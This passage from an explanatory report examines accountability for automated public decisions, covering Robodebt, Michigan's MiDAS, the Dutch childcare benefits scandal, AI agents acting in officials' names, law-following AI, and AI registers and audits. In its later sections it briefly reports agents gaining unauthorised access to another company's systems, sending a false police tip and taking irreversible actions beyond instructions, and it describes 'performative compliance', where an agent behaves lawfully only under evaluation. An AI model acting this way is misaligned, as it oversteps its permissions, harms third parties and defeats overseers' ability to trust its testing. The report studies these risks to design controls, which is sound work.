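| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

An earlier, smaller review of computer-only cases produced the more widely quoted error rate of 93%. The cases that staff handled may have differed from the others, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate with staff involved fits the experimental evidence that adding a human reviewer does not make a poor system safe. It also suggests that the agency's rules were flawed as well as its software.

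The agency refunded about $21 million. Some claimants also wanted compensation because the agency had taken their money without giving them a fair chance to respond. A state is normally immune from claims for damages in federal court, so Grant Bauserman and others sued in Michigan's own courts under the state constitution. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves the remedy to another branch of government or they already have an adequate remedy. The dissenting judges thought creating such a claim was the legislature's job. The state settled about three months later for $20 million.

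The ruling helps victims avoid the problem of many hands. Bauserman did not have to prove which manager approved the questionnaire or who programmed the ten-day deadline, because his claim was against the state. Individual US officials are much harder to sue, because qualified immunity protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* in 2019, a federal appeals court allowed a separate claim against several of the agency's officials to continue despite this defence, but no court has ordered any of them to pay.

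Claimants in that case also sued Fast Enterprises, which built MiDAS, SAS, which supplied software for detecting fraud, and CSG Government Solutions, which helped manage the project. No court has ordered these companies to compensate anyone either. The agency's director moved to another state job in early 2017.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays many parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a model that learned from earlier cases to decide which applications its staff should check. The model gave each application a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff who received a high-scoring file were not told why its score was high.

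Only this system resembles the learning machines Matthias had in mind. If a parent had asked why the authority picked her, even the official handling her file could not have given a proper answer. But the score only selected parents for checks, and people made the decisions that ruined families.

The worst of these was an all-or-nothing rule. If a family received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid €200 of its own share of the costs, the authority could reclaim the entire €12,000. Officials believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which stopped them from getting an ordinary repayment plan. In some investigations, it cut off hundreds of families at once because they had used the same childminding agency. The authority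 could apply the rule, label parents and cut off groups of families without a risk model.

A parliamentary inquiry published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on January 15, 2021. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, had already resigned in 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, stepped down as Labour Party leader. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later and led the next government.

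Dutch prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the state has immunity for much of its official work. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 for an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. These fines moved public money from one part of the state to another, so they probably did more to publicize the violations than to punish the authority.

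The government offered every recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had accepted roughly 40,000 of them. The flat payment is far more generous than Australia's, although Dutch families had often faced much larger demands. Parents who lost more than €30,000 need an individual assessment, and many have waited years for one. According to the national statistics office, courts had also placed more than 2,000 children from affected families in care, but nobody has established how many of these placements the debts caused.

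### Who bore the consequences

| | Robodebt | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Australian taxpayers: A$746 million in refunds, then A$112 million and A$475 million in compensation | The state of Michigan: about $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | Dutch taxpayers: at least €30,000 for each recognised victim |
| Who lost office | No minister resigned over it | No elected official; the agency's director changed jobs | A junior minister in 2019 and the whole cabinet in 2021, though the prime minister returned |
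| Who was personally sanctioned | Reprimands, fines or demotions recommended for four serving officials | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | No official was prosecuted |
| What the software supplier bore | No outside supplier to sue, as the department ran its own system | Legal costs, but no damages ordered by a court | No outside supplier to sue, as the authority developed its own model |

Taxpayers, including the victims, paid in every case. This is still better than leaving the victims to sue individual officials, few of whom could afford to compensate 381,000 people.

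Political and personal consequences did not coincide. The Dutch cabinet resigned collectively, which acknowledged the wrong but did not distinguish ministers who had caused it from those who had joined the government later. In Australia, by contrast, investigators carefully separated the conduct of individual officials, but by then most of them were beyond the reach of sanctions. Canberra Daily quoted de Somerville as calling the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

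Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone only partly explains Robodebt and MiDAS, because those systems had removed most of the operators who could have taken the blame. Australia's Public Service Commission praised the junior staff who had raised concerns. The person closest to the machine was the benefit recipient, who had to find old payslips or answer a questionnaire she might never have seen. If she failed, the agency concluded from its own lack of information that she owed money or had committed fraud. Elish's warning applies better to offices where an official signs what an AI system recommends.

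### What automation caused and what people caused

A clerk applying the same rules on paper would have averaged the woman's A$26,000 and reached the same false debt as the Robodebt software, so the mistake lay in the policy. Simple arithmetic could have predicted it, so Matthias's argument does not apply. Hiding the legal advice was a failure of management and, for several officials, of honesty.

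Automation made the policy's effects far larger. The department wanted to pursue 866,857 mismatches from the scheme's first three financial years. At the old rate of about 20,000 reviews a year, reviewing them would have taken its staff more than 43 years. In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. Under the old procedure, a compliance officer reviewing each case could also have noticed that someone had worked for only half the year.

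In Michigan, managers were responsible for treating silence as evidence of fraud and for sending questionnaires to accounts that people no longer used. The software was responsible in the narrower sense that it turned each unanswered form into an accusation before anyone could telephone the claimant. Parents in the Netherlands suffered mainly because of a harsh law, how officials and courts interpreted it, and an institution that assumed they were cheating. The model made things worse by directing more suspicion at people without Dutch citizenship, but someone had chosen to include citizenship as a factor.

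In all these cases, the reply to Matthias is largely right, because people made the decisions and investigators who had the documents could identify many of those people. But it may not hold for chatbots. An agency could test a language model carefully, find that it is right 99.9% of the time, and still send someone a ruinous demand that neither its staff nor the supplier could have foreseen, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that error.

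The agency should compensate people harmed by an automated system's error even if no one could have foreseen it. Blame depends on what someone knew, but a government can pay compensation without finding anyone at fault, and it is fair for the public to bear the cost of automation's mistakes because it also saves money from automation. Officials are still responsible for what they do after the error. If complaints show that a system is producing false debts and an official leaves it running, the official is as responsible for that decision as for any other.

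A supplier's responsibility should depend on what it contributed. A company that programmed exactly the rule an agency ordered has a reasonable defence, unless it knew that the results were wrong. But if a company trained a model and can change it quickly, it has made important choices that its customer cannot inspect. Agencies could require such suppliers, by contract, to hand over evidence after a failure and to share the cost of errors that come from the model. A small city has little power to negotiate these terms alone, so national governments would do better to write standard terms for every public body to use.

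Governments can also decide, before they turn a system on, who will be held responsible for it. The official named under an Australian deeming provision may know nothing about how the system works. It would be more useful to name a senior official who must approve the legal advice and test results in writing and who has the power to stop the system. If one person had been required to sign both the 2014 legal opinion and the comparison showing that 95% of the debts differed, it would have been much harder for anyone to claim not to have known.

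That official would also have to remain answerable after leaving. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a law letting the government make disciplinary declarations against former public servants and agency heads. In August 2024 parliament confirmed that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads, which made the findings against Campbell and Leon possible. However, the commissioner still could not sanction either of them.

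## AI agents that act in an official's name

It is harder for a senior official to answer for an AI agent than for a program like the one used in Robodebt, because an agent works out its own steps, including some that nobody in the official's office foresaw.

### One licence file, step by step

An agent combines a language model with ordinary software. The model reads the task and writes a request to use a tool, such as the licence database or the office's email. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. The model only produces text, and the office's software turns that text into an email or a changed record, so the office can use the software to block, delay or log any step.

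Suppose the café's food licence is due for renewal, and a licensing officer assigns the file to an agent.

| Step | What the agent does | What the office needs at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the file | Reads the application and past inspections | Identity: an account of the agent's own that names the officer who assigned the case |
| 2. Check the requirements | Finds no current hygiene certificate | Logging: which documents and which version of the rules the agent read |
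| 3. Request the document | Emails the owner and sets a deadline | Authority: a legal power to demand the certificate, and a deadline taken from the rules |
| 4. Record a finding | Enters "no valid certificate" in the register | Logging: a mark that an agent made the entry, with the old entry kept |
| 5. Send the notice | Informs the owner that the licence will lapse | Approval: by an officer with the power to decide, before the notice goes out |

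If the agent works through the officer's own login, the audit trail attributes everything to her, and an auditor cannot tell her entries from the agent's. Giving the agent its own account solves this with little effort.

An agent's access to records is easy to confuse with legal authority to use them. The agent's account may be able to open the owner's tax records even though the law does not let a licensing office consult them. The software checks only passwords and permissions, so it will allow the search.

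If the agent takes 40 small steps per file and the officer must approve each one, 200 files will require 8,000 approvals, and she will soon stop reading them. She should instead approve only the steps that change someone's legal position. The notice clearly does that, although a court might still ask whether anyone had made a decision. The register entry in step 4 is easier to overlook, but an inspector may act on it before the owner receives anything.

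Even a complete log may not explain the agent's actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The officer therefore needs to be able to check the agent's finding against the file herself. She can easily confirm that a certificate is missing, but a finding that the owner is "unsuitable" is harder to check, so an agent should not be the one to record it.

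### When agents hand work to other agents

Suppose the owner sends a blurred scan of her certificate, and the licensing agent passes it to a contractor's document-reading agent, which returns "date unclear, possibly expired". The licensing agent then enters "no valid certificate". The officer who approves the notice sees only that entry, with no sign that the date was unclear.

The officer may not know the second agent exists. Her office's log contains a question and an answer, while the contractor holds the log of how the second agent reached that answer. If the second agent used the first agent's account to search other databases, those searches are wrongly recorded as the first agent's. Switching off the first agent may not stop the second.

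Agents can also work against each other. One might renew the café's licence while another suspends it over an unpaid fee. Blycha and colleagues ask what chain of command applies when agents conflict, and point out that courts answer such questions slowly and after the event, if at all.

An office can prevent some of this by including the case number, the responsible officer's name and the limits on what the agent may do in every handover. A receiving agent should never have wider permissions than the one that sent the work. The office should also store each answer in its original wording, so that a note such as "date unclear" stays in the file.

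### What governments have put into use

Governments have announced far more agents than they have shown to be working. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in December 2025 that all its staff could use agents for multi-step work, such as managing meetings, reviewing products before approval and supporting inspections. Use was voluntary, and officials remained responsible for the results. The FDA has deployed these agents, but offering them to all staff does not show how many use them, or for what. America.gov, by contrast, still only answers questions.

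In January 2026 the British government announced that Anthropic would help it build an assistant for GOV.UK, to be piloted first with people looking for work. Such an assistant would act for the citizen rather than for an official, which would shift risk to the citizen. If it enters the wrong earnings on a benefit claim, the department may treat the error as the claimant's because she signed the form.

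The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious target, which is to convert 50% of government operations, services and tasks to agents within two years. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) describes an August workshop at which more than 100 federal officials began the strategic part of the project. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government had enlisted 17 partners by late November. These are steps in a plan and do not measure how much work agents do. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes an advisor. Mira, an assistant for the public, is due in March 2027.

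The country has also issued a decree-law on who is responsible for such systems, as Al Amir (2026) reported on December 8 in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. Federal bodies may use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without waiting for each law to be amended. Using AI does not count as delegating a power, and responsibility stays with the authority that holds the power. AI systems may not exercise discretionary powers, though they may analyse a case and recommend a result. People must be told if AI played a substantive role in preparing a decision that has legal consequences for them.

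As written, this is stronger than a deeming provision alone, because it combines responsibility with a limit on discretion like the one in German law. The limit will be hard to reconcile with the 50% target if officials accept agents' recommendations in bulk. The law also preserves people's rights to object and to seek review, but the country has few other independent forums. Its Federal National Council is mainly advisory, and voters cannot remove the government.

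### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, its online portal for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet. He promised that decisions on public tenders would pass "into the hands of Diella" and that they would become "100% incorruptible", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

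Legally, Diella is not a minister. The constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, and the president's decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The decree gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* quotes similar wording, "creation and operation".

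There is no evidence that Diella has decided a tender. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still a chatbot in February 2026, and that an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. According to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. In a speech published in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system and that Diella was "being prepared" for it. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions, which is very different from what Rama originally promised.

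The planned tasks differ greatly in risk. Diella is to assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates. Errors in these files would be fairly easy to find and correct. Rama also wants Diella to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Whoever sets the specification can often determine who wins, so anyone who wanted to rig a tender would benefit from controlling Diella's instructions.

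Software that cannot take a bribe still does what its operators configure it to do, and those operators may be corrupt. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the director and deputy director, though nobody had been indicted by August 2026. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development.

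The decree gives Albania's parliament someone to question, but it would be less useful to a losing bidder, who needs a contracting official to explain why her bid scored lower and a body that can order a new evaluation. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August it had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

### Staff who can refuse

Until now, a government that wanted to break the law on a large scale has needed many people to help. Some of them may refuse, tell a journalist or resign. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals alerted the country, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

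Even an objection that fails can help a forum later. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities gave in to DOGE, but his email objecting to some of the grant cancellations helped the court establish who had actually made the decision. An obedient AI agent in his place would have sent the cancellation letters without recording an objection.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting an unlawful order, independently of the others. If the order needs 50 officials, the chance that at least one does so is

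1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%

If three officials supervise agents that do the rest, the chance falls to

1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 14%

Real officials influence one another, and a leader can choose loyal ones, which is also much easier when he needs only three.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025) applies a similar concern to the US presidency. According to unitary executive theory, the constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, but in practice no president can direct its roughly two million civilian employees. In a reply, DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein as saying that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional." AI could remove that practical constraint. Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a presidential "oracle", an automated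 system that would apply the president's wishes throughout the agencies.

This is one of five routes by which Rozenshtein expects AI to concentrate power. An abstract published by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) lists others, including emergency powers to deal with AI crises, near-perfect automated enforcement of the law and AI-driven propaganda. Officials now ignore many minor violations, partly because they lack time and partly out of mercy. An agent that pursued every violation would give whoever controlled it grounds to act against almost anybody.

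Rozenshtein's argument is a forecast, and no government has yet replaced most of its staff with agents. But in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect that AI "will come for the federal workforce" under this administration or a later one.

Human refusal is also a crude check. Officials have used it against lawful policies, as many did in the American South when courts ordered them to desegregate schools. An elected government can fairly complain when staff quietly obstruct a programme that voters chose. In Robodebt, junior staff raised concerns, but their superiors carried on for years. A government that gives up this check should still replace it, because refusal works best where other controls are weakest, when the people at the top are breaking the law.

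### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

One proposed replacement is to build refusal into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey the people they work for only within the law. An agent would refuse an order to break, for example, core parts of criminal or constitutional law. In the paper's view, programmers no longer need to translate a few statutes into code, as earlier scholars imagined, because language models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language.

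The law would also place duties directly on the agent without giving it a person's rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation and looks for precedents in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that lack legal personality. Penalties do not deter software, so the duties would mainly serve as a standard for developers to train towards and agencies to test against. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want agencies to do this testing before an agent receives any government power, and to include tests in which someone orders it to break the law.

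Passing such a test does not guarantee that an agent will keep behaving lawfully. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully under evaluation and differently once oversight weakens. Agents have already broken rules without anyone ordering them to. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) describe how OpenAI's internal agents spent days gaining unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also list an incident in which agents from Anthropic sent a false tip to a real police department.

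AI agents should not copy every part of the check that civil servants provide, because an agent could send false tips. A civil servant who leaks a document risks her career, which discourages careless accusations. An agent faces no such risk and might send thousands. It should refuse improper orders, record each refusal and the reason where an independent inspector can read them, and leave any outside reporting to people.

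A harder problem is deciding what the law is. Suppose that in early May 2026 an aide had told an agent to delete a batch of the president's chat logs. The Justice Department's lawyers had by then called the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, and a judge had not yet ordered White House staff to follow it. If the agent accepted the government lawyers' view, any president could disable a statute by getting an opinion from his own staff. If it relied on its supplier's view instead, a private company would be settling a constitutional dispute.

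In that case the agent would not need to settle it, because deletion is permanent and waiting for a court would have done the White House very little harm. An agent could apply the same test elsewhere by declining acts that are clearly illegal or that a court has forbidden, passing disputed acts to a person if they would be hard to undo, and carrying out the rest. People would still have many arguments about what counts as clearly illegal, as human officials already do.

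Critics can also ask why software should overrule an elected government. While an office still has staff, an agent's refusal does not overrule anyone, because the official can do the act herself and answer for it. But an office that has replaced its clerks with agents cannot process 200,000 claims by hand, so a refusal gives the company that trained the model a veto. A legislature should therefore write a short, public list of the orders that government agents must refuse, and courts should be able to correct how an agent interprets it.

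Even an agent that followed the law perfectly would replace only part of what people do. Officials sometimes leak or resign over policies that are lawful but cruel, while the law-following agent that O'Keefe and his co-authors describe would carry those policies out.

### Owners, limits and stop powers

Simpler controls do not depend on what an agent will refuse, and the first is to name an owner for each agent. Blycha and colleagues propose the most elaborate version, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would list every agent and link it to one or more identified people or organisations. Each agent would carry a machine-readable legal document defining what it may do, and software would check every act against that document and the law then in force before allowing it. Revoking the document would end the agent's authority.

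For the café's licence, such a document could allow the agent to read licence files and request missing certificates, but not to send a notice without an officer's approval. This would connect the agent's technical access to its legal authority. Ordinary code can check a rule such as "no more than 50 notices a day", but a rule such as "request only relevant documents" has to be interpreted, probably by another model, which can also be wrong. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture cannot cover agents outside the framework, and list its threat model and empirical validation among their open questions. An agency can adopt the main idea without waiting for a registry, by recording each agent's owner, powers and limits.

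Agents are publicly known to have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so harm of that kind is now foreseeable even if nobody can predict the particular error. An official who deploys an agent without limits, or without a way to revoke its authority, could therefore not plead that its behaviour surprised her. This argument draws mainly on negligence law, and courts have yet to test it on public officials and agents. If courts accept it, the responsibility gap described by Matthias becomes much smaller. The gap would remain where an office took every reasonable precaution and the agent still did harm.

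An agent's owner needs enough time and information to supervise it, or she will be blamed for faults she had no real chance to catch. Limiting how much the agent can do helps her more than adding another approval step. If an agent may send 50 notices each working day and the owner checks a sample every Friday, a new fault can affect at most 250 people before she has a chance to find it.

Stopping an agent is getting technically easier. Nvidia released a platform in September 2026 that confines each agent to a closed environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave, using separate hardware. But the officials who ran Robodebt could always have stopped it and lacked the will. At least one person with the power to suspend an agent should therefore work outside the team that benefits from it, for example in an ombudsman's office. A suspension also has to cover any agents the first one passed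 work to, and leave someone in charge of the unfinished cases.

Whether a decision counts as reversible should depend on what the recipient can undo. The licensing office can restore a lapsed licence in a minute, but the café owner cannot recover a weekend's takings or the food she threw away. An office could let an agent renew straightforward licences by itself and require an officer to decide every refusal or lapse. Customers might fall ill if a licence is wrongly renewed, so an agent should not renew one where the last inspection found a serious problem. The office could hold other notices for a day before they take effect and give the owner the telephone number of someone who can cancel them.

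## Registers, impact assessments and audits

A café owner can phone to stop a mistaken notice only if she receives it and realises it is wrong. Many people never learn that software affected their case, so some governments also examine AI systems without waiting for a complaint. They publish registers of the systems they use, assess risky ones before staff rely on them, and let auditors check them afterwards.

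### The US federal inventory

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish the list. Each entry is a "use case", meaning one purpose for which the agency uses AI. The intelligence agencies are exempt. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses, so it does not have to include the targeting software Maven.

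Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, but part of the increase came from changes in reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 because it began listing research projects it had previously left out, a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

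The inventory does reveal programmes the public might not otherwise hear about. The health department, for example, listed tools to search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders on diversity. But Brookings notes that the inventory leaves out AI that agencies used through DOGE, so it would not have alerted anyone to the ChatGPT prompts behind the cancelled humanities grants.

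The definition of AI leaves another gap because it excludes software that follows only rules written by people. Robodebt averaged incomes with a fixed formula, so a US agency that copied the system would not have to list it.

### Which uses count as high-impact

Agencies have further duties if a use is "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to services. A use can be high-impact even if a person approves each result. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding on benefits and loans, detecting fraud against government services and screening job applicants. An official who disagrees must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

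For each high-impact use, the agency must

- test the system before using it, if necessary by sending it queries and studying the answers
- write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and get the signature of the official who accepts the risk
- monitor the system for harm
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
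- offer the people affected a human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback.

An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, but must reconfirm the waiver every year and publish a summary.

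The signature is probably the most useful requirement, because it gives a committee or court a named person to question.

The weak point is the phrase "principal basis". Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. FedScoop reported that they decided another 110 were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are, and that many argued the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is better because an agency judging its own system has a reason to say that an official made the decision.

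However, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those with a risk label in 2024 still had one in 2025. Thirty-two lost their label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department.

In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That advice is hard to reconcile with the Office of Management and Budget's presumption that AI used to screen applicants is high-impact, unless a person actually evaluates each applicant.

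### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet the requirements or switch the systems off. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was not complete.

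The Energy Department relabelled two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Five departments, including Homeland Security, had posted no update. Homeland Security's agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. The public can't tell from a blank field whether an agency skipped a test or just didn't report it.

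FedScoop described only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. This offers limited reassurance, because an agency that can relabel a system does not need a waiver, and a new label, unlike a waiver, does not have to be reconfirmed every year.

Auditors can question an agency about a missing inventory, as they did at the Small Business Administration. The agency published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, and its first appeared in March 2026, two months late. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, asked why, officials could not say and blamed missing documentation and staff turnover, GAO reported.

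In September 2026 the agency's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers denied that the pilot was high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general disagreed and had the better argument, since OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes both loans and fraud detection. The pilot might have been exempt from the seven requirements, but agencies still have to list pilots in their inventories.

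The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Nobody appears to have faced a penalty there or at the agencies that missed the April deadline. After GAO's report, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the agency to report to Congress on its AI every year, according to FedScoop. The agency had ignored its existing reporting duty for years. GAO had already recommended in an earlier audit that 15 agencies correct their inventories.

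### One row for a chatbot

An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest federal agencies gave a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Yet chatbots take up very little of the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists 20 common uses of commercial AI that agencies may report collectively, such as writing first drafts, summarising long reports and searching for agency information. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has a single row for first drafts, which shows that staff use Microsoft's Copilot and that it has between 1 and 100 users.

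This is sensible for routine work, since nobody would read a register of every email. But suppose the permit officer works for a federal agency, pastes one application into Copilot, asks whether to refuse it and follows the answer. That may well be a high-impact use, because the classification depends on what she does with the output, not on which product she used. If so, the agency should report it individually. But the agency compiles its list once a year, only she knows what she asked, and nothing in the list's row for first drafts would show that she had used Copilot this way.

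Auditors could find such cases by reading a random sample of chat logs. If staff ask the chatbot to decide a case in 2% of their conversations, the chance that a sample of 150 contains at least one is

1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 95%

An auditor can learn more about everyday use of AI from an agency's logs than from its register, but only if staff use official accounts and the agency keeps the logs. Federal records law often does not require it to keep them.

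### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses. It covers hand-coded rules as well as machine learning, so it would have covered a scheme like Robodebt. Before using a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

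The answers about risk produce a raw score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool cuts the raw score by 15%. The result determines the system's level.

| Level | Score | Typical effect of a decision | Outside experts who review the system | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
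| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | None | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term, probably reversible | At least one | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | Lasting, hard to reverse | At least one | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent | At least two | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a system recommends which disability benefit applications to refuse. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the questionnaire has only 100 risk points.

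- Effect on applicants: 25 out of 40, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without income for months.
- Data: 20 out of 30, because the system reads medical records.
- Design: 13 out of 30, because it learned from past cases and staff can't fully explain its output.

The total is 58%, which is Level III, so a person must make each decision. If the department documents its bias tests, appeals process and staff training well enough to earn 80% of the points for reducing risk, the score falls to 58% × 0.85 = 49.3%. That is Level II, at which the system may refuse people by itself.

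Those measures may help, but a wrong refusal harms the applicant as much as before. The department also answers the questions itself, and when its total is close to a boundary, it has a strong reason to answer in its own favour. A fixed rule that a person must decide any refusal of a subsistence benefit would be safer than relying on the total.

In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University counted 303 automated tools across the Canadian government, which had published 18 impact assessments. Many of the tools did not need one because they predated the directive or did not affect decisions about individuals. In November 2025, the government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems. Like the US inventory, the impact assessment is poorly suited to an officer's query about a single case, since she would have to answer 106 questions before using the chatbot.

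### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. Each record states what the tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how staff check its results. GOV.UK Chat has a record. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but as a matter of policy, with no legal penalty for non-compliance. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, and the House of Commons committee that examines public spending criticised the slow progress.

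The EU's AI Act classes many public-sector AI systems as high-risk, including those that assess whether people qualify for benefits. Before first using one, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights, send the results to a regulator and register its use in an EU database. The body must also assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Police and immigration authorities register their use in a section of the database that the public cannot see.

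Most of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but that year's amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply for systems already on the market before the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes the design. A benefits office that bought a scoring system in 2025 could therefore run it for about five years without registering it.

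The Act deals with general chatbots better than the other schemes do. An authority that uses one for a high-risk purpose, such as assessing benefit claims, can become subject to the heavier duties of a system's developer. That should discourage agencies from adopting chatbots for this work, but it won't help when a single employee asks a chatbot a question, unless someone finds out.

### The case that AI makes government easier to examine

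Caputo is much more hopeful. Governments hired experts to deal with complicated problems, and courts and legislatures then struggled to follow what the experts did. The law came to require more procedure as a result, and that procedure has itself become hard to follow. Changing one number in a US air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

AI could make all this easier to understand. A congressional aide could ask it which assumptions an agency's cost estimate depends on and how the estimate would change under different ones. A system is also easier to correct than a workforce, because a court order to fix an agency's software improves every later case, while overturning one biased clerk's decision may not change her next one.

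Caputo would have agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on when making rules or deciding cases. It would record

- what part the system plays in decisions, and how often staff overrule it
- its data, its accuracy for different groups and any attempts to make it fail
- how the agency monitors it, and every change to it
- who is responsible for it, and what the supplier refuses to disclose.

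If an update materially changed who gets a benefit, or why, the agency would have to give notice of the change and explain it. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the system had passed an independent audit. He calls this standard "deference to audit". A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw.

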